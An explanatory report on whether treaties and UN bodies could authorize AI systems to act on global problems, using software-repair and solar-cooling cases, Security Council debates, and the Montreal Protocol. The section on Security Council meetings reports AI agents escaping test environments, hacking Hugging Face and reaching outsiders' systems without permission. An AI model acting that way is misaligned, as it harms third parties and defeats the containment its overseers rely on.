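# Whether treaties and United Nations bodies can authorize AI to act on global problems

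## What would it mean for states to authorize an AI to act on a global problem?

In international relations, an authorization is an act by which a body with standing permits an actor to do something it would otherwise have no right to do. States give authorizations mainly through treaties, which are written agreements under international law, or through the bodies of the United Nations (UN), an organization of 193 member states. The recipients are usually other states or organizations that states have founded. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this practice because some AI systems can now pursue a long task with little supervision, and some conceivable tasks, such as securing the world's software or cooling the climate, would affect almost everyone. This raises the questions of whether states could authorize an AI to carry out such a task and, if they did, who would hold the authorization.

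Much of what an AI system does needs no permission from the world at large because it does not interfere with other people. Suppose developers build every system to follow one rule, that it must not harm or intrude on others, whatever else its operator asks of it. Call this rule the harm-avoidance floor. A system can respect the floor by holding back, which requires nobody's consent. But a system that sets out to repair strangers' computers or alter their weather acts on people who never asked it to. Good results do not settle whether it was entitled to try, just as a successful operation does not excuse a surgeon who ignored the patient's refusal. If the patient had agreed, the operation would not have been an intrusion. Nobody can ask eight billion people for their consent to action on a global problem, so any agreement has to come from somebody who can speak for them.

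### Two invented cases

In the software case, a group of states deploys AI agents to find and repair security flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. *Treaty-Following AI* defines an AI agent as a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and pursues a difficult goal on its own, using tools such as web search. The action is separable, meaning that the states can limit it to the territory of those that agreed. The agents work only on a list of networks in the participating states, so they do not enter the hospitals of a state that declines. That state keeps its flaws and may end up somewhat worse off, since attackers can study a published repair to learn what was wrong.

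Consent matters here because repair carries its own risks. An agent that writes and runs code can accidentally change how a program works and open a new vulnerability, according to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. Uninvited repair would also raise a legal problem. According to the essay, a government breaks international law if it sends AI agents to undermine another country's sovereignty, for example by causing physical harm or interfering in democratic processes abroad. It is less clear whether a well-meant repair that breaks nothing would be illegal.

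In the cooling case, an AI system runs a fleet of aircraft that release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. The system controls how much they release, where and when, and adjusts this as temperature readings come in. This action is inseparable, meaning that it affects every state once anyone takes it. Winds carry the particles around the globe, and rainfall may shift along with temperature, so the climate changes even for states that refuse to take part.

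The organizers of the software repairs can get consent one state at a time. With the same method, the organizers of the cooling would need every government's consent, and a single refusal would block the plan unless some body has the right to decide for all of them.

### Permission and the right to give it

An authorization's mandate defines the task, its limits, its duration and who supervises it. A mandate for the repair agents might let them fix flaws in listed hospital systems for two years, forbid them to read patient records, and require a report to the hospital after each repair. A mandate for the cooling fleet might cap the cooling at half a degree and give a scientific board the power to ground the aircraft. Permission covers only what is in the mandate, so an agent that read the patient records would be acting without authorization, even if it had a good reason.

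An authorization may be legal but not legitimate, or the reverse. Legality is conformity with law, here mainly international law. Legitimacy is the moral right to decide for others, which gives them reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even if they disagree. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, develop this idea for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They call such reasons "content-independent", meaning that a person has a reason to follow a rule whether or not the rule itself is good, as someone does after joining a club and agreeing to its rules. They distinguish the moral right to rule from the widespread belief that an institution has it, so an AI programme could be widely trusted and still lack legitimacy. They also set the standard lower than full justice, because states disagree about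 what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions that met its own ideal, no institution would get enough support to work.

Correct legal procedure does not guarantee legitimacy either. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states consented to it in the recognized legal way, since many of those governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. A dictator's consent could make it legal for the repair agents to enter a country's hospitals, but it would not show that the country's people had agreed.

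Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defines a way of making decisions as legitimate when its decisions can create duties for those they direct, regardless of what the decisions are. He adds that legitimate authorities sometimes "grant permissions to agents to impose costs" (agents here are actors of any kind) that those agents could not normally impose. His examples include the Security Council, when it purports to authorize a humanitarian intervention, and the WTO's dispute settlement system, which lets a state restrict trade with a country that has broken its trade commitments. In Christiano's view, such a permission makes it rightful to impose the costs, even when the decision was controversial. The cooling fleet would need this kind of permission because it would probably reduce rainfall for some farmers. But the argument works only if the authority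 is legitimate, and by using the word "purports", Christiano leaves open whether the Security Council is.

An authorization can permit an act, give others reason not to interfere, and oblige some of them to help. The permission goes to whoever runs the fleet or the repair agents. Even a government that argued against the cooling and lost would have reason to leave the aircraft alone. Help might mean money, weather data or the use of airfields. The United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organization in 1945, contains a clear legal duty to help. Article 2(5) requires members to give the UN every assistance in any action it takes in accordance with the Charter, and Article 48 lets the Security Council determine whether all members or only some of them carry out its decisions.

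An authorization may have one of these effects without the others. States could admit the repair agents to their networks but promise nothing more, so each hospital could still withhold its passwords. The effects also matter to different degrees in the two cases. When a state opens its own networks to repair, outsiders have little to object to. The cooling fleet needs the governments that refused to authorize it not to interfere, and an agreement among other governments gives those that refused no obvious reason to hold back.

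### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Government representatives first negotiate a treaty's text, often at a conference that the UN convenes. They also choose a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). States then sign the treaty. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without further papers, while anyone else needs a document called full powers. For most multilateral treaties, signing only obliges a state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's terms.

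Ratification is the formal act by which a state confirms that the treaty binds it. After signing, the government has time to seek approval at home, often from its parliament, and to pass any laws it needs. The *Treaty Handbook* warns against confusing parliamentary approval with ratification. A vote in parliament does not by itself bind the state towards other states, so the government must also give the depositary a signed instrument of ratification. Ratification generally has no deadline. A state that did not sign can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect in a single step. Either way, the obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force, normally under conditions set in the treaty itself, such as a minimum number of ratifications.

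These gaps could cause problems for an AI mandate. A state that has signed but not ratified a software-repair treaty has not yet authorized the agents to work on its systems. Some treaties allow provisional application, under which a state carries out the terms before finishing its domestic procedures. This might help with flaws that attackers are already exploiting, although the state can stop at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise.

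The whole procedure depends on state consent, meaning a state's agreement to be bound. Christiano writes that in the normal case states must comply with international law only when they have consented to it, with exceptions such as customary law, whose obligations states inherit. A treaty can therefore authorize the software repairs, because the agents enter only the networks of states that join it. It cannot by itself oblige a government outside the treaty to accept the cooling.

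### What the General Assembly and the Security Council can decide

The UN offers a possible way round a refusal, because its members have agreed in advance to let the Security Council decide certain matters for them. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, does not have that power. It needs a two-thirds majority on important questions, including peace and security and the budget, and a simple majority on the rest. In practice, members adopt most resolutions by consensus, without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Under Articles 10 and 14 of the Charter, the Assembly can take up almost any international question, but it can only make recommendations to member states on those questions. A resolution in favour of the cooling fleet with 180 votes behind it would surely carry moral weight, but a state would not break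 the law merely by ignoring it.

Money is an exception. The Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the expenses among the members, which must pay their shares. So it could perhaps fund a UN software-repair programme, but it could not order a state to admit the agents.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council is the only UN body whose decisions bind every member state (Mishra 2026, *Security Council*), aside from the Assembly's power over the budget. The Council can also make recommendations, which are not binding. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Permanent members used the veto seven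 times in 2023 and eight times in 2024, compared with often one or two times a year, and sometimes none, in the years after the Cold War. More than fifty UN members have never held a seat on the Council. Nine governments could therefore make a binding decision on the cooling fleet on behalf of all 193 members, provided that none of the permanent five vetoed it.

The Security Council's primary responsibility is for international peace and security, which doesn't cover every global problem. Article 2(7) of the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Council applies enforcement measures. A public hospital's software looks like such a matter, so the repairs would be harder to impose through the UN than the cooling, though imposing them is also least necessary.

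### Who would hold the permission

Authorizing an AI could mean authorizing a state or an international organization, which then uses AI to do the work. It could also mean authorizing the AI system itself, which would then hold the permission and the duties that come with it. International law currently has no way to authorize an AI system itself.

Law assigns rights and duties to persons in the wide legal sense. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, counts human beings, corporations, governmental bodies and intergovernmental bodies among them, and mentions more unusual examples, including a river in New Zealand and temples in India. Far fewer kinds of legal person can make treaties. Every state has the capacity to do so under Article 6 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and the preamble of a 1986 Vienna convention recognizes a similar capacity in international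 organizations.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1949 that the UN is a legal person and can bring claims, even against governments outside it. According to *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, the Court also defined an "agent" of the UN broadly, as any person whom a UN organ has charged with a task, whether or not the person is paid or permanently employed. That definition applies to persons, and current law universally treats AI systems as objects, according to *Treaty-Following AI*. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares demanding that AI systems follow the law today to demanding that cows or rocks follow it.

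A lawful mandate for the cooling would therefore name a state, a group of states or an organization, and would treat the AI system as equipment, like the aircraft. Naming a company instead would be difficult. Companies build most of the leading AI systems, but international law does not bind them directly, as Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* observes, so a treaty could bind a company only through the state that hires or regulates it.

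If the system is equipment, its user would presumably be responsible for its mistakes. Chesterman explains that the law already treats electronic contracts this way, so an algorithm's error binds its user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Responsibility is less clear in international law. Just Security warns that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, whereas AI agents may act in ways that nobody predicted. States do have a duty of care over what others do from their territory, but a state that took care might not be liable for a disaster that nobody foresaw. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that the parties write into the treaty that it covers their use of particular AI systems, and that they treat what those systems do as conduct of the state that deployed them, under a developed interpretation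 of the existing rules on state responsibility. For the cooling fleet, the parties would agree beforehand which state each release of particles would be attributed to.

States could change the law to make an AI system a legal person. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1949 that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a legal person with standing even toward states that had not recognized it. Some advocates of legal personality for AI want it because a system able to hold duties could also bear liability. Chesterman answers that most legal systems could grant AI personality but none has to, and that for now none should. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to seek damages from the car, which owns nothing. *Treaty-Following AI* objects that international personality would separate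 the system from the state that deployed it and blur that state's responsibility. In the cooling case, a country whose monsoon had failed would have a claim against a computer system with no money, while the governments that launched the fleet could point to the mandate as a defense.

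## Has any treaty or UN body authorized AI to act, and who proposes it?

As of early December 2026, none of the main international instruments on AI authorizes an AI system to act on a global problem. They inform governments, give them somewhere to talk, or set conditions on how they use AI. The best-known proposals for new agreements would not directly authorize AI to act either, since their supporters mostly want to slow AI development or share control over it.

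### What the existing instruments do

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had drafted, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both are recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly went a little further and created two standing processes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who review the evidence and report on it every year, but they do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence.

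Such advice could matter a good deal to an AI mandate. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. States would want to read that account before deciding whether to admit repair agents to their hospitals. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue could admit the agents on the states' behalf.

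The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the text on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, each party must apply the convention to AI use by its public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other private uses. If a party ran the repair agents, the convention would constrain how it ran them, but would not entitle the agents to enter anyone's network.

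Ratification has also been slow. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and sixteen countries and the EU signed within about a year. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it cannot count towards those three. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists a signature by Albania from June 2026 but no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention was apparently not in force by mid-2026.

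### What governments told the Security Council

The Security Council could do more than advise, but so far it has used its meetings on AI to hear speeches. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 31 December 2025, four of its members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement about AI and peace that has no legal force. The Stimson Center describes the statement in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

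On 23 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, France convened the first Security Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days of the July break-in, and that Anthropic's models had reached outsiders' systems during tests in four other cases. These agents entered strangers' computers without permission, which the harm-avoidance floor forbids. Unsurprisingly, the speakers talked about keeping AI under control and hardly at all about giving it new tasks.

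Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told ambassadors that no country alone could contain risks such as catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and the loss of human control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

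The heads of the two American companies also asked for international rules. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments that are accountable to their people to shape those decisions. He also proposed common standards for measuring what AI can do, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly found weaknesses. The proposal for secure channels comes closest to the software case, but it concerns sharing information, and whoever runs a network would presumably still decide what to do about a flaw.

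Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also asked for ways to verify that states keep such commitments, common tests of dangerous behaviour, and a system to notify other states of serious incidents. These measures would limit AI or help states monitor it.

The United States opposed even that kind of structure. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global governance, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The day before, President Donald Trump had rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the General Assembly.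 He called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), and described oversight as a "globalist scheme", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

Washington was more willing to deal with Beijing directly. During President Xi Jinping's visit that same week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel helps the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not give either government, or any AI system, a right to act in other countries.

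China presents itself as the defender of the UN route. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says it does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. At the September meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and warned against blocs that force others to take sides. Russia's representative was more restrictive. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports the representative's position that each state should set controls on AI at the national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

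The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate about resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked states to agree on minimum standards for the most advanced systems and on common methods for checking their risks. The day before, at a summit in Barbados, he had urged them to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risk, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So states have yet to write even the general rules for managing AI's risks, and any mandate for AI to act would probably have to build on those rules.

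Fu, speaking for China in the same debate, called the UN the main channel for governing technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. By that standard, sending repair agents into a country that had declined them would be wrong even if the repairs worked.

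The clearest discussion of what a machine may do to people was about weapons. Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding treaty about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), about 100 countries had pushed for such negotiations in Geneva the week before, without success. The Council also has a new informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November. Press accounts of the September and November meetings describe speeches but no vote on a mandate.

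Trump and Kratsios rejected global control over the development of AI, but nobody seems to have asked them whether the UN could let an AI system do a particular job. A software-repair programme would not have to slow down any American company. However, a mandate needs a supervisor, and an international body with the power to halt an AI programme would look much like the governance that Kratsios told the Council to avoid. The United States can veto any binding Council decision, so a Council mandate is unlikely while it holds this view.

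### A proposal to stop development

Outside governments, the most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization. MIRI's staff think AI much smarter than humans, often called superintelligence, would endanger everyone if companies built it before learning how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

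The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a new AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. A training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low enough to prevent a company from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

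The parties would also ban some research, since better methods can make a model stronger without more computation. They would track chips from the factory onwards and keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, in monitored facilities (sixteen cost about half a million dollars in 2025). Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would stay legal, or training new ones.

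An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each would in effect hold a veto, since neither could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues justify this partly by the two countries' current power, as most leading AI development takes place there. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve each change. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

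The restrictions, by contrast, must apply to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The researchers expect most states to join for security and access to permitted AI, and would pressure the rest through sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting their projects. The plan therefore involves claiming authority over holdout states, but governments rather than AI would exercise it, and they would use it to prevent AI development.

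Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or who expects researchers to learn to control such systems in time, would weigh the drawbacks differently.

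An agreement like MIRI's would be compatible with some mandates. States could still send an existing model to repair hospital software, if the model was good enough. They would have to authorize the repairs separately, because permission to run a model on a monitored chip does not determine whose computers it may change. If a task such as controlling the cooling fleet needed a much more capable system, the training limits might prevent anyone from building it.

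### A proposal to build AI jointly

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, wants a group of governments to build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan and includes a draft treaty. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which MacAskill defines strictly as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that states set up to own and run a global communications satellite system. MacAskill expects many of the plan's specifics to be wrong and does not currently intend to develop it further.

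The project would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to make China more likely to join later. He leaves China out as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it.

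Members would hold shares in the project and vote in proportion to them. The United States would get 52%, and the other eight founders would get 15% in total. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23%, though companies would get no votes. The project would reserve the last 10% for all countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. MacAskill's draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the reserved shares would presumably give non-members income but no vote.

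Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, meaning at least six of the nine. They include:

- which company builds the system, and what limits apply to the values and behaviour it is trained to have
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
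- whether to exclude a would-be member, or to declare that a country is not in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement, and whether to amend the treaty

The requirement about founders appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States would need only about 15% more. Under the draft treaty, it might get these from later members even if most of the other founders objected.

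MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders.

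MacAskill suggests that shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips could persuade the United States to accept the proposal. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets. He admits that such threats look implausible now, but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed that AGI was close.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not attacked members and had verifiably refrained from training models above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the project's permission. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MIRI's ceiling. In return, the country would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in products made with AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all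 AI-related trade.

MacAskill admits that such a small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, since he thinks the most likely alternative is one country making all the decisions. His argument supports the project over American control, but it doesn't establish that nine governments may decide for the other 184 UN members.

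The project comes closer than MIRI's agreement to letting an AI act on a global problem, because its members would own a very capable system and vote on when to deploy it. They could agree to use it to repair software in their own countries. Their vote would not bind non-member countries, however, and the promise about sovereignty would rule out uninvited repairs there. It is less clear whether members could use the cooling fleet, which might change a country's rainfall from outside its airspace. The project's mandate would have to settle whether that violates the country's sovereignty, and MacAskill's draft does not address the question.

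AI could become powerful enough to make legal authorization irrelevant. Forethought also considers the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities jump within months or a few years. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the first project to build AGI might then become a de facto world government. Forethought therefore recommends that a coalition of democracies develop AGI under explicitly temporary arrangements, with credible reassurances for everyone else. The draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

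### Proposals to negotiate later

MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Governments would define in advance which AI capabilities should trigger the convention. Once a system reached those capabilities, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties on the problems ahead. Forethought considers this feasible if countries reach agreements quickly enough, but is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

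A month is a very short time for making a treaty. The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's convention after signing it. Governments could perhaps agree on texts within a month and apply them provisionally while their parliaments considered them. But they would have to do most of the drafting beforehand, and the United States would have to stop while it was ahead, which its government currently refuses to consider.

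In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. A framework convention first commits states to broad goals and regular meetings, and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. States did this for climate change, adopting a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets, in 1997.

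Neither proposal is an authorization, but both could lead to one. For example, states that had joined a framework convention could negotiate a protocol on software repair, with a list of networks and a supervisor. The format does not guarantee that they would agree.

### The UN or a smaller coalition

Supporters of UN leadership mainly argue that AI will affect everyone. Guterres told the Council in November that the issue was power: who shapes AI, who oversees it and who benefits. He added that most states, including many developing ones, had had little say so far. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy, which in his view the international community also had to regulate to benefit from it safely. He urged states to write the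 rules within the UN.

MacAskill agrees with much of this. He thinks a UN-led project would have greater legitimacy and a better chance of including China, whose absence could lead to a race or even a conflict. But he prefers a coalition of democracies because he thinks it is more feasible, less exposed to Security Council deadlock and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments. A small group can also agree sooner, and he expects its members to restrain one another, since each would fear that another might use the project to dominate it.

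In MIRI's case for a small group, Scher and colleagues choose the governments that could stop the most advanced AI development, whatever their political systems. One of the two leading members would be China. MacAskill wants members he would trust to own the result of that development. Guterres starts from the people AI will affect, which leads to a much larger group.

A coalition is enough for the software repairs but not for the cooling fleet, which would change the weather in countries that had no part in the decision. MacAskill's nine founders might have the aircraft and the AI system to fly them, but they would have no right to decide for those countries. The UN has a better claim to do so, but the deadlock MacAskill fears is a real obstacle because the United States and Russia both hold a veto and both oppose moving control over AI to the international level.

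## What does the Montreal Protocol show about acting on a global problem by treaty?

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. They acted by treaty rather than through the Security Council, so its vetoes did not apply. Every country has since joined. Members can tighten many of the treaty's limits by a vote that binds even the countries that voted against the change. An AI mandate would need a similar voting rule if it had to cover governments that disagreed with some of its terms.

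### From a framework to binding limits

Refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam once contained large amounts of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and the oceans, air currents carry such gases up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, especially over Antarctica, where the air gets cold enough to form clouds that promote the reaction.

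In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, like the one CIGI has proposed for AI, so its parties promised to do research and take appropriate measures but did not agree to limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialized countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of fire-fighting chemicals called halons.

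To take effect, the Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, so small users could not have launched it alone. It entered into force on 1 January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including the EU. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls it one of the rare treaties to achieve universal ratification. That took until 2009, 22 years after the signing.

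### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the Protocol by amending it or by adjusting it. They need an amendment to add a new chemical or a new kind of obligation, and they have adopted five, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and a state that doesn't ratify one can remain a party to the rest of the Protocol.

An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and no state has to ratify it. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the treaty's secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote "as a last resort". The decision binds every party, including those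 that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies them.

A two-thirds vote has never been enough by itself to pass an adjustment. Until the 1990 amendment took effect, the states in the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could together block an adjustment however many small countries wanted it. *The London Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced this condition with a requirement that the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Developing countries make up about three quarters of the parties today, so without this requirement they could outvote all the industrialized countries. In 1990, when they were a smaller share of the parties, the requirement mainly protected them.

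The parties have made adjustments at seven of their annual meetings, most recently in 2018, and no adjustment is known to have needed a vote. The power to vote may have mattered anyway, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. The limits tightened quickly. The original Protocol would have allowed industrialized countries to use half as many CFCs in 1999 as in 1986. Adjustments lowered the limit to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential and some production for developing countries.

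Adjustments can also loosen the rules. In 2018, the parties allowed a few small uses of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), temporary substitutes for CFCs, to continue, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment. This kind of exception does little harm to the ozone layer, but the same freedom to loosen the rules could be a serious problem in a mandate for AI.

### How the Protocol drew states in

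In 1987 a country could have stayed outside the treaty, kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. Article 4 discouraged this by restricting trade with non-parties. The version the parties agreed in London required them to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in 1993. The parties also listed products containing the chemicals so that they could ban imports of those too. A country outside the treaty risked losing both its supply of CFCs and its export market for refrigerators.

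A non-party could avoid the trade limits if the parties found that it was obeying the rules and it supplied data to prove it. The London Amendment extended the definition of a non-party to include any state that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical. A state that had joined the Protocol but declined a later amendment could therefore face trade limits on the chemicals in that amendment.

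The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year of the chemicals it originally controlled could delay compliance for ten years. These countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and needed cheap refrigeration as they grew richer. The delay let them join the treaty without immediately giving up that refrigeration.

Developing countries also received money from the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created and richer countries pay into. The fund covers their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another chemical. Their duty to cut is tied to this support. If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can notify the other parties that it is unable to comply, and nobody can then use the non-compliance procedure against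 it until the parties have met to consider the problem.

For the Fund's first three years, governments set a budget of $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but both countries could also foresee the ban on exports to non-parties, which was due in 1993. The trade limits, the extra time and the Fund came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the accession dates how much each contributed. They probably also reinforced one another. Trade limits alone might have looked as if the countries that had caused the problem were punishing poor ones, and rich countries could still have profited from staying outside the treaty if it had offered only money.

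At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties gave the Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years. The secretariat calls the total adequate, but it is little more than half of the lowest estimate from the parties' own expert panel. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the panel put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion.

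### Results and remaining gaps

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. WMO reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that under current policies the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

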